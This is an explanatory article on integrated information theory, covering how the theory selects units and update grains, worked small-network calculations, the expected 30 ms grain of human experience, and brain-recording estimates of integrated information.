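# Integrated information theory, temporal grain and the effect of clock speed on consciousness

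## Integrated information theory and the question of speed

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first proposed in 2004. It holds that an experience is identical to a certain causal structure that a physical system specifies over itself. Unusually, IIT includes a mathematical procedure that can in principle determine whether any physical system in a given state is conscious, to what degree and in what way. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa et al., 2023) sets out the current version.

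The procedure has to select a length of time as well as a set of parts. A brain changes on many time scales, from that of an ion channel opening to that of a person making a decision, and under IIT only one of these scales can matter to a given experience. This raises the question of whether speed affects consciousness. If every process in a copy of a neural network ran a thousand times faster, would the copy be more conscious than the original, less conscious, equally conscious, or conscious in some other way? Intuition gives no firm answer, partly because "speed" and "amount of consciousness" can each mean several things.

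### From experience to its physical substrate

Tononi and his colleagues start with experience, whereas most scientific approaches start with the brain and ask how it produces experience. Tononi's group looks for properties that every conceivable experience has, called axioms, and then turns each axiom into a requirement on the physical substrate, called a postulate. In the theory, a substrate is a set of units that someone could observe and manipulate, and a thing exists physically if it has cause–effect power, meaning that it can both affect other things and be affected by them.

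A preliminary axiom states simply that experience exists. The other five pair up with postulates as follows.

| Axiom | The experience | The substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | must have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is this specific one | must select, in its current state, a specific cause state and effect state |
| Integration | is one whole | must do so as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts |
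| Exclusion | is this whole, neither less nor more | must do so as one definite set of units |
| Composition | has a structure | must contain subsets with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

Someone waking in a bedroom sees the left and right sides of the room together (integration) but not the wall behind their head (exclusion).

Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axiom to postulate as an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction. It relies on further assumptions about the world, two of which matter for time. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, assume that the universe consists of a finite number of units and that there is a finest grain, at which the smallest units change state in discrete steps. They need both assumptions because applying the theory requires repeatedly finding minima and maxima, which might not exist in an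 infinitely divisible world.

### Units, updates and the transition probability matrix

IIT's proponents analyse networks in which each unit is either ON or OFF, and all units move from their present states to their next states in a single step, called an update. The transition probability matrix (TPM) is a table that lists the probability of each next state given each present state. To fill it in, an experimenter, real or imagined, sets the system to every possible state and records what follows. Tononi and Boly hold that this table completely captures a substrate's causal power, without adding properties such as mass or charge.

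A hypothetical two-unit network shows how the table works. Unit B always takes the state A had one step earlier. Unit A takes B's earlier state nine times out of ten and the opposite state otherwise.

| Present state | Next: both OFF | Next: only A ON | Next: only B ON | Next: both ON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both OFF | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A ON | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only B ON | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
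| Both ON | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The table of transition probabilities doesn't record how long an update takes. If the probabilities stay the same, so does every number that IIT derives from them, whether an update takes a microsecond or a week.

### φs, complexes and Φ

If both units are ON, they will both be ON again with probability 0.9, whereas the chance level, averaged over the four possible present states, is 0.25. The formula for intrinsic information multiplies the probability by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to chance, which gives 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25), or about 1.66 "intrinsic bits" (ibits). The logarithm grows as the system departs further from chance, while the probability multiplying it shrinks as the system's influence spreads over more possible states.

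System integrated information (φs) measures how much of this hold the system loses when it is cut at its weakest point. Cutting a connection means replacing its signal with random noise. With noise on the connection from B to A, the probability that both units stay ON falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the loss is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.76 ibits. The loss is 0.90 with noise on the connection from A to B, and 1.66 with noise on both. Cuts are compared by their loss per connection, which is 0.83 when both are cut. The weakest point is therefore the unreliable connection from B to A, and φs is 0.76. IIT also requires the same calculation for the system's causes and uses the lower result; in this network the two results are equal. Tononi and Boly justify choosing the weakest cut by a "principle of minimal existence", according to which nothing exists more than the least it exists.

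Many overlapping sets of units can have a φs above zero. A complex is a set whose φs is higher than that of every set overlapping it, and only a complex can be a substrate of consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues give a three-unit example in which one pair of units has a φs of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and one member of the pair alone has 0.04, so the pair is the complex. The third unit becomes a background condition, which still influences the pair but contributes nothing of its own to the experience.

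Once the complex is known, a second calculation determines what cause and what effect each of its subsets specifies within the whole, and how these causes and effects overlap. The result is the cause–effect structure, which IIT identifies with the character of the experience. Each component of the structure has its own value of integrated information. The sum of these values, called structure integrated information (Φ), is IIT's measure of the quantity of consciousness. Φ can rise steeply with the number of units. According to Tononi and Boly, a complex of two units can have a Φ of at most 14 ibits, and one of four units about 5,000.

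φs determines which set of units exists as a conscious whole, and at what grain, while Φ measures how much consciousness that whole has. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by researchers outside Tononi's group, describes the relevant grain as the one that maximises both φs and Φ, but the 4.0 paper uses φs alone to select it. Under that rule, a description of a system with a very large Φ can be rejected in favour of one with a smaller Φ, if the second has the higher φs.

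### Why the grain in time must be definite

So far the units and the length of an update have been given in advance, but in a real object they are not given. The units of a brain could be regions, neurons, molecules or atoms, and for any of these, as Albantakis and colleagues point out, the updates could last minutes, seconds, milliseconds or microseconds. Each choice gives a different TPM for the same piece of matter, and potentially a different φs. Without a further rule, the same neurons might simultaneously support one experience at a grain of ten milliseconds and another at a hundred.

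Albantakis and colleagues read the exclusion postulate as requiring an entity to have definite borders and a definite grain of units, updates and states. They choose between candidates using the "principle of maximal existence", which holds that what exists is what exists the most. They argue that if a high φs is the reason for counting a set of units as one entity, it is also the reason for denying that status to any overlapping candidate with a lower φs. The argument applies to grains as well as borders. The chosen grain may be coarser than the finest one, with units and updates built out of several smaller ones.

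One testable implication of Tononi and Boly's account is that a change too fine to alter the state of any unit at the winning grain can affect the rest of the brain without affecting experience. For example, a neuron might fire slightly earlier, and the person would notice nothing.

Exclusion is the most contested axiom. Barrett and colleagues consider it a reasonable assumption, but the only axiom that introspection does not make obvious. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has objected that it makes a system's consciousness depend on matter outside the system, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that experience is intrinsic. Barrett and colleagues answer that intrinsicality only rules out dependence on an observer's point of view. Exclusion has a different odd consequence for time, since it makes a system's consciousness at one grain depend on the integrated information of the same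 matter at all other grains.

The wording of the axiom has also changed in a way that bears on speed. In a 2015 encyclopedia article, Tononi wrote that an experience is definite in its content and its grain, and that "it flows at the speed it flows". This made definite speed a feature of experience itself, and a definite grain in the substrate looked like its physical counterpart. The 4.0 axiom states only that experience is "this whole". Albantakis and colleagues now include the flow of time among the properties that an experience can lack, as may happen in meditation or under drugs, and they require a definite update grain only of the substrate. In version 4.0 the feeling of flow therefore needs a separate explanation, whereas a reader of the 2015 wording could suppose that halving the grain would double the speed at which experience flows.

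### What "faster" and "more" can mean

In engineering, speed often means clock rate, the number of elementary steps a device makes per second. In IIT, the length of a complex's intrinsic grain, the grain at which its φs is highest, is a count of the finest updates. Its duration depends on how long each update takes in the physical device. A grain of thirty updates lasts thirty milliseconds if each update takes a millisecond, but thirty microseconds if each takes a microsecond. For people who run simulations, the relevant speed is the number of simulated seconds per real second. This can be very low even when the clock is fast, since a processor that makes a billion steps per second may need an hour to simulate one second of brain activity.

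Felt duration is separate from all of these. Tononi and Boly summarize their view of time as "being is not happening". On their account, the experienced present, including its sense of flow, is a static structure that a system specifies in a single state. They propose that this structure comes from units connected in a directed grid, where influence runs mainly one way. A state lasting some tens of milliseconds could then support the experience of a musical phrase lasting a second or more, depending on the number of units in the grid. They also suggest that changes in the grid's connections may explain why time seems to slow down or speed up during strong emotion or deep meditation. If they are right, felt duration depends on the system's connections and current state, and their account does not tie it directly to how quickly the next state arrives. They have not yet found clear evidence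 for these grids in the brain.

"More consciousness" can also mean several things. IIT defines Φ for a complex in one state, which Barrett and colleagues compare to a single reading of an instrument. A system can also have more distinct experiences each second by changing state more often, even if Φ in each state stays the same. One could also total Φ over an hour or a lifetime, but the result depends on how one adds. Suppose a complex has a Φ of 100 ibits in every state and goes from 50 updates a second to 100. Its average Φ is still 100. The sum over all updates in a second doubles from 5,000 to 10,000, while Φ multiplied by clock time does not change. The theory's formulas give no reason to prefer one total to the other.

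Even counting an unchanging system's experiences is difficult. Barrett and colleagues discuss a grid of logic gates that all stay inactive. They read IIT as implying that the grid has one experience when someone assembles it and no more until its state changes. Tononi and Boly describe experience as a structure that is "constantly renewed", which suggests that an unchanging system might have the same experience again at every update. Faster updates add repetitions of the experience on the second reading but nothing on the first.

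### The dispute over the theory

IIT's conclusions about fast or slow systems hold only if IIT is correct, and many researchers believe that it is not. In 2023 a large group of them signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience. Critics repeated the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and Tononi and colleagues replied that the real conflict was between their paradigm and the view that consciousness is determined by the functions a system performs.

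Some evidence supports the theory. IIT inspired research that led to the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and clinicians have used it to assess unresponsive patients. Barrett and colleagues accept these results but note that they also fit other theories, and that the index is a proxy for Φ that does not approximate it mathematically.

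Their more serious objection is that Φ has no definite value for a real brain. The formulas require the probability of the next state given the present state alone, at every grain being compared. At many grains, a real system's next state also depends on earlier states, so the formulas give no unique answer. Researchers have so far computed Φ only for small model networks without such memory. A further difficulty is that the most successful theories in physics describe fields that evolve in continuous time, with no smallest time step to start from. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether a revised IIT could overcome these problems.

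## Small networks: how the theory selects a grain

Tononi's group has applied IIT's rule about grain to networks of a few logic gates, because the calculation soon becomes impractical for larger ones. The researchers first calculate a network's φs at the finest grain, where each gate is a unit. They then recalculate it after combining gates into larger units, or several updates into one, and compare the results. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) describes the current method. Its title refers to the units that a complex has at the grain where its φs is highest.

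### What defines a macro unit

A micro unit is the finest unit that an experimenter could manipulate and observe. It has exactly two states, and its update has no shorter steps inside it. A macro unit combines several micro units, several updates, or both. Four things define it:

- Its constituents, the micro units inside it.
- Its update grain, written τ, which is the number of micro updates that determine its state.
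- A mapping, which assigns ON or OFF to every sequence of states that the constituents could pass through in τ updates.
- Its share of the background, meaning the units outside the system that may carry its influence to other macro units.

One kind of mapping, coarse-graining, bases the macro state on how many constituents are ON, regardless of which ones. Another, black-boxing, bases it on the states of particular constituents, usually the one that sends signals out, and ignores the rest. A neuron is a natural black box because other neurons respond to whether it fires. Its synapses, cell body and axon do different jobs, so averaging their states would mean little.

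Many other mappings are possible. A unit with k constituents has 2^(2^(kτ)) − 2 mappings over τ updates, excluding the two that assign the same state to everything. Two constituents have 14 mappings over one update and 65,534 over two. Four constituents have about 10^77 over two updates.

Macro units, like micro units, can have only two states. If a macro unit had ten, mechanisms inside it would have to distinguish them, and a cut between macro units would leave those mechanisms intact. In the view of Marshall and colleagues, the macro grain's φs would then include causal power that belongs to the micro grain. An experimenter can still usefully describe a neuron by its firing rate, which has many possible values.

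The assignment of background gates to macro units matters only when τ is greater than one, because a gate outside the system needs more than one update to pass a signal from one macro unit to another. Each background gate may be assigned to only one macro unit, and two macro units may not share a constituent, because otherwise the calculation would count the same causal power twice. If several assignments are possible, the theory uses the one that gives the system the highest φs.

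Macro units can also contain smaller macro units, which Marshall and colleagues call meso units. If a meso unit's state spans four micro updates, and a macro unit's state spans two meso updates, the macro unit has a τ of eight. Units in the same complex can have different grains.

### The sliding window

A macro unit's state depends on the last τ micro updates, including the current one. This window moves forward one step with each micro update.

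Consider a macro unit with a τ of four that contains a single gate and is ON whenever the gate was ON in at least two of the last four updates. If the gate goes through the states OFF, OFF, OFF, ON, ON, OFF, OFF, OFF, the macro unit is OFF at the fourth update, turns ON at the fifth and turns OFF again at the eighth. It is therefore ON for three micro updates, which is shorter than its grain of four.

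So the update grain does not limit how often a macro unit can change. A system whose units have a τ of 30 could enter a new macro state at every micro update. Dividing the number of micro updates per second by τ would therefore give the wrong count of the system's distinct experiences per second. The calculation of φs, however, does use a whole step. It measures how strongly the present macro state determines the macro state over the next τ updates, a period that does not overlap with the present window.

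### Which macro units are admissible

Without some restriction, one could group unconnected gates and call the group a unit. Marshall and colleagues illustrate the problem with four gates in a square, each of which responds strongly to its horizontal neighbour. They ask whether two vertical neighbours can form a macro unit.

If the vertical neighbours have no connection, the pair has a φs of 0, while each gate alone has 0.024. If an ON neighbour raises a gate's chance of being ON next by 0.01, the pair has a φs of 0.005, still less than a single gate's. The pair scores higher than its members, and so may serve as a macro unit, only when the researchers increase this influence to 0.25.

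A macro unit's constituents, considered as a small system, must have a higher φs than any other system that could be built from the same micro units and background at an equal or finer update grain. Marshall and colleagues call such a unit "maximally irreducible within". Unlike a complex, a macro unit may belong to larger systems with a higher φs, because the theory maximises the φs of the whole complex, not that of each unit.

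The researchers apply the rule in rounds. They begin with the micro units, find the groups that pass, treat those groups as possible units, and look for new groups that contain them. They stop when no new units appear.

### From the micro table to the macro table

Calculating the φs of a system of macro units requires a transition probability matrix (TPM) for those units. Marshall and colleagues derive it from the TPM of the micro units in four steps.

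1. They remove indirect influences. When they calculate the next state of one macro unit, they replace the signals that reach the insides of the other macro units with noise. Unit 1 then cannot act on unit 3 through the gates of unit 2. A background gate keeps only the signals that come from the macro unit it serves and from that unit's share of the background.
2. They multiply the remaining probabilities along each path, which gives the probability of every possible sequence of τ micro states from each starting state.
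3. They account for the background. For effects, they start it in its actual present state, and for causes they infer its probable past state. In both cases it can change during the sequence.
4. They convert sequences into macro states. Setting a macro unit to ON means putting its constituents through every micro sequence that the mapping counts as ON, with equal weight for each. They then add up the probabilities of all the following sequences that count as ON, and do the same for OFF.

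After this, φs is calculated as it is for micro units, with no further reference to grain. The last stage is to find the highest φs among all admissible systems that share any micro unit, although critics doubt that a unique highest value always exists.

### Three computed examples

Marshall and colleagues apply the method to networks of two, four and eight gates.

| Network | Highest φs at the micro grain | Macro system | Update grain | φs of the macro system |
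|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gates | 0.005 | one unit of two gates | 1 | 0.788 |
| Four gates | 0.044 | two units of two gates | 1 | at least 1.004 |
| Eight gates | 0.135 | two units of four gates | 2 | at least 1.118 |

In the two-gate network, each gate is an unreliable AND gate that responds to itself and its neighbour. If both gates are ON, each will be ON next with probability 0.95. Otherwise the probability is 0.05, except for a gate that is OFF while its neighbour is ON, where it is 0.06. Both gates are OFF in the state under study. Replacing a neighbour's signal with noise raises a gate's chance of turning ON only from 0.05 to 0.055, so a cut between the gates has almost no effect, and φs is 0.005.

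The best macro unit is ON only when both gates are ON. The other three gate states count as OFF, and the probabilities that both gates turn ON from these states are 0.0025, 0.003 and 0.003. An OFF macro unit therefore stays OFF with a probability of about 0.997, while an ON one stays ON with a probability of about 0.90. Since a single unit has no parts to separate, all of its intrinsic information counts as φs. The effect value is 0.863 and the cause value is 0.788, and φs is the lower of the two.

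The four-gate network is an example of coarse-graining. Each gate usually turns ON when both gates of the opposite pair are ON, and the other gate in its own pair influences it less. While all four gates are OFF, adding noise to one input of an AND gate has no effect as long as the other input stays OFF. The network therefore has weak points, and its four gates together have a φs of only 0.020, compared with 0.044 for each pair alone. If each pair is treated as one unit that is ON when both its gates are ON, the two units largely copy each other's state, and their φs is 1.004.

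The eight-gate network is an example of black-boxing and the only one of the three with a longer update grain. It has two mirror-image halves. In the left half, gates A and B tend to copy gate G, the output of the right half. Gate C, the output of the left half, tends to turn ON if A or B is ON. A fourth gate responds to the other three and weakly influences A and B. Each half can form a macro unit because its φs of 0.030 is higher than that of any group inside it. The state of each macro unit is the state of its output gate over two updates.

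Two updates work here because of the wiring. A signal from G reaches A and B after one update and C after two. Over a single update, C responds only to gates in its own half, so the output of one half takes at least two updates to affect the output of the other. The update grain matches the number of steps between them.

These results show that φs can be higher at a macro grain, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose networks in which they expected it. For the two-gate network, they tried all 14 mappings over one update. For the larger networks, they tested one promising mapping and did not search the others, so 1.004 and 1.118 are lower bounds on the maximum φs. The eight-gate result shows that some macro system scores higher than every micro system, but two updates may not be the best grain for that network.

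### Why a single micro unit does not gain

Marshall and colleagues state that a single micro unit can never have its highest φs at a macro grain. Their reason is that the unit's next state depends only on its present state, so errors accumulate from one update to the next.

If a unit keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each update, the probability that it is in its original state after two updates is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, because it must have switched either twice or not at all. The φs of a single unit of this kind is p × log₂(2p), where p is the probability that it is in its original state.

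| Update grain | Probability of the same state | φs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.35 |

The probability continues to fall towards 0.5, where the present state gives no information about the future one. Unlike a single unit, a network of several units can overcome this loss, because a longer grain may join parts that have little direct influence on each other in one update.

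### Earlier results on grain in time

The idea that a longer time step can have more causal power is older than the current method. *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) used effective information, a measure of how strongly a system's mechanisms constrain its past and future states. According to Hoel's doctoral dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), the 2013 study combined units, updates, or both, and found that effective information could be highest at a macro grain. Effective information does not test whether a system is more than a collection of separate parts, so *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis with Φ. It found that Φ can also peak at a macro grain if the micro units are noisy or degenerate, meaning that several past states lead to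 the same present one.

All of these results relied on coarse-graining. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, added black boxes and obtained more detailed results about updates. They used Φ as defined in an earlier version of IIT, where it also selected the grain, so their numbers are not comparable with the φs values above.

One example network has three XOR gates, each of which turns ON if exactly one of its two inputs is ON. Every signal between the gates passes through a relay, which delays it by one update. When all nine elements are treated as separate units, Φ is 0.25. When each XOR gate and its two relays are grouped into a black box and treated as one unit over two updates, Φ is 1.875. At the micro grain, only the three XOR gates have irreducible causes and effects, because a relay alone does not determine what its XOR gate will do next.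 That depends equally on the other relay. Over two updates, each pair of XOR gates jointly determines the state of the third. A cut then damages all three of these relationships, whereas at the micro grain it damages the causes and effects of only one gate.

A larger network has 55 NOR gates in five groups of 11. Each gate turns ON only when all its inputs are OFF.

| Update grain | What the units do | Number of units | Φ |
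|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOR | 55 | 0.453 |
| 2 | AND or OR | 20 | 0.080 |
| 4 | MAJORITY (ON if most inputs are ON) | 5 | 2.333 |

Φ falls when the grain lengthens from one update to two, then rises to its highest value at four. Someone who stopped searching at two updates would wrongly conclude that the finest grain has the highest Φ. Most of the other groupings had a Φ of zero, because no single update grain allowed all their units to affect one another.

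Marshall and colleagues also analysed a published model of the cell cycle in fission yeast, in which eight ON/OFF elements represent proteins that control cell division. They considered every grouping of the eight elements into black boxes over two, three and four updates, a total of 124,176 macro systems. In an average state of the cycle, only 278 of these had a Φ above zero. Five systems were local maxima throughout the cycle, meaning that no neighbouring choice of elements, grouping or update grain had a higher Φ. One was the original network at a grain of one update, another had a grain of three updates, and the other three had a grain of four. Biologists may have reasons to study all five levels, but under IIT only the global maximum could be a substrate of consciousness.

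The 2026 method corrects several features of this earlier work. In 2018 the researchers tested whether a macro system was integrated by cutting connections between micro elements, and these cuts often split a macro unit. Marshall and colleagues now consider this inconsistent with the claim that the system exists, for itself, as a set of macro units, so they cut only between those units. The old cuts had helped to limit arbitrary groupings, and the new method does this by requiring each unit to be maximally irreducible within. Background units, which previously stayed frozen during a macro update, can now change. Each unit can also have its own update grain, whereas the 2018 method required a common one. This could change the scores of the groupings of NOR gates that scored zero because they lacked a common grain, but Marshall and colleagues did not reanalyse them.

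### The requirement of some indeterminism

Another revision, in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026), changes φs itself. The paper argues that the earlier formula gave deterministic systems too high a value. Its example is a single unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can set the unit to ON and then to OFF and observe that each state produces itself. Left alone in the ON state, however, the unit can only ever be ON. The paper concludes that the unit has no alternatives of its own and so cannot make a difference to itself.

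The revised measure, φs, requires a system both to provide alternatives and to select one of them. Intrinsic differentiation measures the availability of alternatives as −log₂(p), where p is the probability of the state that the system specifies. It is zero when the outcome is certain (p = 1) and rises as p falls. The revised φs is the lowest of several quantities: differentiation, the older measure of how strongly the system specifies a state, and the loss caused by the weakest cut, each assessed for causes and for effects. The reason for the change is conceptual, not experimental.

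For a single unit that tends to keep its state, φs now peaks at 0.427, when the probability of keeping the state is 0.744. More reliable units have a lower φs. In the two-unit network used above to introduce φs, the specified state follows with probability 0.9, so differentiation is only 0.15 ibits and the revised φs is 0.15 instead of 0.76. Larger systems can more easily have both alternatives and strong selection. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over all other states, φs for a six-unit system is highest when the specified state has a probability of about 0.34, still far above the chance level of 0.016.

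Mayner and colleagues recalculated the example of two AND gates with different error rates. At the original error rate of 0.05, the theory no longer selects the macro grain. An OFF macro unit stays OFF with a probability of about 0.997, so its differentiation is about 0.004 ibits, and its φs cannot exceed that. The macro unit scores higher than the two separate gates only when the error rate is above 0.096.

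They did not recalculate the larger examples, but the published probabilities allow a partial check of the four-gate network. When both macro units are OFF, the probability that both remain OFF is about 0.986, which limits the macro system's φs to 0.020. A single pair of gates still has a micro-grain φs of 0.044, so this macro system no longer has the higher value, although one with another mapping might.

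The revision also affects Marshall and colleagues' claim, made using the older φs, that a single micro unit never gains from a longer update grain. For the unit that keeps its state with probability 0.9, the revised formula gives 0.15 over one update, 0.29 over two, 0.40 over three and 0.35 over four. The accumulation of errors now raises the value up to three updates, because it supplies alternatives. This is an inference from the formula, since Mayner and colleagues did not apply the revised φs to longer update grains.

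The consequences are greatest for digital circuits, because engineers design gates to be as reliable as possible. In a perfectly deterministic circuit, differentiation is zero at the grain of the individual gates, so the revised φs at that grain is also zero, however the gates are connected. The network of XOR gates and relays from 2018 would score zero both over one update and in its black-box form over two, since every transition in it is certain. Rare errors raise differentiation only slightly, even though their effects add up across a system. A million gates that each fail independently once in a billion updates have a total differentiation of about 0.0014 ibits.

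A nearly deterministic circuit might do better at a longer update grain. The single-unit formula gives a best grain of about 36 updates for a unit that keeps its state with probability 0.99, and about 360 million for a unit that makes one error in a billion updates. If this result carried over to whole networks, reliable hardware would tend to have a much longer intrinsic grain, measured in updates, than unreliable hardware.

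Mayner and colleagues warn against equating differentiation with randomness in the smallest parts. A macro state usually corresponds to many micro states, which can lead to different outcomes, and background fluctuations can also reach the system during a long macro update. A macro unit can therefore have many alternatives even if its gates are almost deterministic. If a real circuit has a φs near zero at the level of gates and single updates, its φs at coarser grains is still unknown. The theory selects a longer update grain in only one of the 2026 examples, the eight-gate network, and that result still depends on the older φs.

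## The human brain: an expected grain of about 30 milliseconds

No one has calculated the intrinsic grain of a human brain, but Marshall and colleagues expect an update grain of the order of 30 milliseconds. They assume that the brain's intrinsic units are minicolumns, narrow vertical groups of roughly a hundred neurons in the cortex. They chose 30 ms because it agrees with experiments on perception, in which two stimuli less than a few tens of milliseconds apart tend to seem simultaneous, and a stimulus that changes faster than that tends to look steady.

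The 30 ms figure is therefore an estimate from perception, not a computed maximum of φs. It depends little on the assumption that the units are minicolumns. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2025) uses the same figure but assumes that the units are single neurons. There is no obvious reason why φs should peak at the same grain for a single neuron as for a group of a hundred.

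### How far perception can fix the grain

Earlier estimates were longer or vaguer. In 2015 Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that each experience covers "a hundred milliseconds or so". In 2016 Tononi, Boly, Massimini and Koch gave a range from a few tens to a few hundred milliseconds. In *Time consciousness* (2021), Kent and Wittmann objected that even this range lies at the low end of the durations researchers propose for an experienced moment, the stretch of time a person seems to take in at once.

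Comolatti and colleagues now distinguish two durations. An instant is the shortest part of an experience that has a place in time, while the extended present is the whole stretch from what feels like "now" back to what is just slipping away. They collect these estimates from the literature:

| Duration | Basis of the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | The shortest gap at which people can tell two stimuli apart in time, or see a light flicker | 10–60 ms |
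| Extended present | Shorter proposals by philosophers | down to 300 ms |
| Extended present | Change that people grasp in a single act when shown brief stimuli | 750 ms |
| Extended present | Ability to hear a rhythm in uniform sounds and to judge intervals precisely | about 3 s |
| Extended present | William James's proposal of 1890 | up to 12 s |

The 30 ms grain corresponds to the instant, and the current theory does not require the experienced present to be as short as the grain. Kent and Wittmann's objection is therefore weaker against this version of the theory.

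Even so, perceptual thresholds give only a rough estimate of the grain. The thresholds for an instant differ by a factor of six, depending on the task. A threshold also need not equal the grain, because a macro unit's window slides forward with every micro update. Suppose two units each have a grain of 30 ms and are ON if they received a signal in the last 30 ms. Two flashes 10 ms apart, each driving one unit, would turn the units ON 10 ms apart. For those 10 ms, only the first unit would be ON, and under IIT the complex would have a distinct experience in that state. Someone who cannot tell which flash came first might lack such a state, or might have it and be unable to report it.

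To derive the grain from the theory itself, researchers would start with the brain's smallest units. Comolatti and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that physical time advances in steps of about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. A grain of 30 ms would then span thirty billion micro updates, and such a unit would have too many possible mappings for anyone to search. Marshall and colleagues accept that researchers will never have the full TPM of a brain and that their method can only guide the search for plausible units. For convenience, they also treat the TPM as constant over a macro update, although they expect a real TPM to change at every step.

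Comolatti and colleagues expect the grain of neurons to depend on how quickly synapses and cells respond, since φs should peak over the interval in which these mechanisms have their greatest causal effect. A calculation on a detailed model of a few neurons could test this idea without relying on evidence from perception, but the same grain might not hold for a complex of millions of neurons.

### Changes that should make no difference

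Under integrated information theory, small shifts in timing below the intrinsic grain should not change experience. Because each intrinsic unit has only two states, ON and OFF, Marshall and colleagues extend this prediction to changes in how fast neurons fire, as long as the unit they belong to stays in the same state.

Suppose, for illustration, that a minicolumn is ON when its neurons together fire at least 50 times in 30 ms. A rise from 55 spikes to 90 would leave it ON. The extra spikes could affect movement or memory, but they would change the person's experience only if they switched another unit in the complex. A fall from 50 spikes to 49 would turn the minicolumn OFF and so change the experience. If a light seems to brighten smoothly, the smoothness must therefore come from different sets of units switching one after another, not from a gradual change inside each unit.

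The brain uses differences in timing that people do not experience. Comolatti and colleagues give the example of brainstem neurons that detect microsecond differences between a sound's arrival at the two ears. Listeners hear where the sound comes from but are unaware of these differences. According to IIT, the brainstem neurons lie outside the complex, and their fine timing affects experience only when it changes the state of units in the cortex.

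Marshall and colleagues' prediction can hold only while the causal connections remain fixed. In IIT an experience depends on what the units could do as well as on their present states, so a change in synapses can alter the experience without changing any unit's state. Comolatti and colleagues predict that strengthening or weakening synapses in the relevant part of the cortex would change how time feels, even if the neurons' activity stayed the same. The requirement that connections stay fixed matters in practice because the relative timing of spikes is one of the things that strengthens or weakens synapses.

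Marshall and colleagues state the prediction without describing an experiment. A direct test would require a person who can report their experience and a technique that controls individual neurons to the millisecond. The experimenter would deliver pairs of spike patterns to one patch of sensory cortex. In some pairs, the two patterns would have the same number of spikes in a 30 ms window but at different times. In others, the patterns would differ enough to change a unit's state. If both the theory and the estimate are right, the person should notice a difference only when a unit's state changes, and their reports should shift abruptly from "same" to "different". Repeating the test with windows of 10 and 100 ms would help distinguish between possible grains.

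The result would be hard to interpret because no one knows how spike patterns map to ON and OFF. If people noticed a change in spike timing alone, a defender of the theory could reply that the change had switched a unit under the true mapping. A fine change can also affect the parts of the brain that control speech or a button press even if, under IIT, the person feels no difference, so correct guesses about which pattern they had received would not settle the matter. The prediction would become a strict test only if researchers first worked out the grain and the mapping from the neurons' causal interactions.

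### Integrated information in brain recordings

Researchers have estimated simplified versions of integrated information from brain recordings. Most of them compared wakefulness with unconsciousness rather than looking for the time step that gives the highest value.

In *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) estimated the structure of causal interactions in the brains of fruit flies and reported that it collapsed under anaesthesia. This result supports a link between such structure and arousal in a very small brain, but it is compatible with many different grains in the waking fly.

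*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* extends the comparison to four mammal species. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, in 15 humans, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. They calculated a measure called Φ_R for every pair of brain regions. Average Φ_R fell under anaesthesia in all four species and with every anaesthetic except one combination of drugs in mice.

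These data cannot reveal a grain of 30 ms. The blood signal takes seconds to rise and fall, and a scanner usually needs about a second or more to image a whole brain, so more than thirty of the expected grains would pass between images. If Φ_R had a peak in such data, the peak could reflect the speed of blood flow as easily as the speed of neurons.

The results also depend on the formula used to calculate Φ. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* compares two measures on recordings from people under anaesthesia and people with severe brain injuries. Φ_R fell in certain regions when people lost consciousness, but an older measure, "whole-minus-sum" Φ, did not fall consistently.

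The older measure, whole-minus-sum Φ, is the information that two regions jointly carry about their future minus the information that each carries about its own. If two regions always do the same thing and each carries one bit about the next moment, the pair also carries only one bit, so the result is 1 − 2, or −1. Φ_R adds back the bit that whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts twice, which gives 0. Regions may behave more alike over long intervals than short ones, so the two measures could peak at different time steps in the same recording.

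Even a study that used a good formula to compare many time steps would face several obstacles. Most recordings show only the transitions that a brain happens to make, but IIT requires the probabilities of the transitions that would follow if someone put the brain into each possible state. Lengthening the delay between two measurements does not create a macro unit, because a macro unit's state can depend on everything that happens during the interval. And a peak for one set of electrodes could be only local, since other units or mappings might score higher.

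Longer time steps also leave less data. One minute of recording contains 60,000 steps of 1 ms but only 2,000 separate steps of 30 ms. Ten units with two states each have 1,024 joint states. If these occurred equally often, researchers would see about 59 transitions from each state at 1 ms and only two at 30 ms. Estimates of information from so few observations tend to be too high, which could produce a false peak at a long time step.

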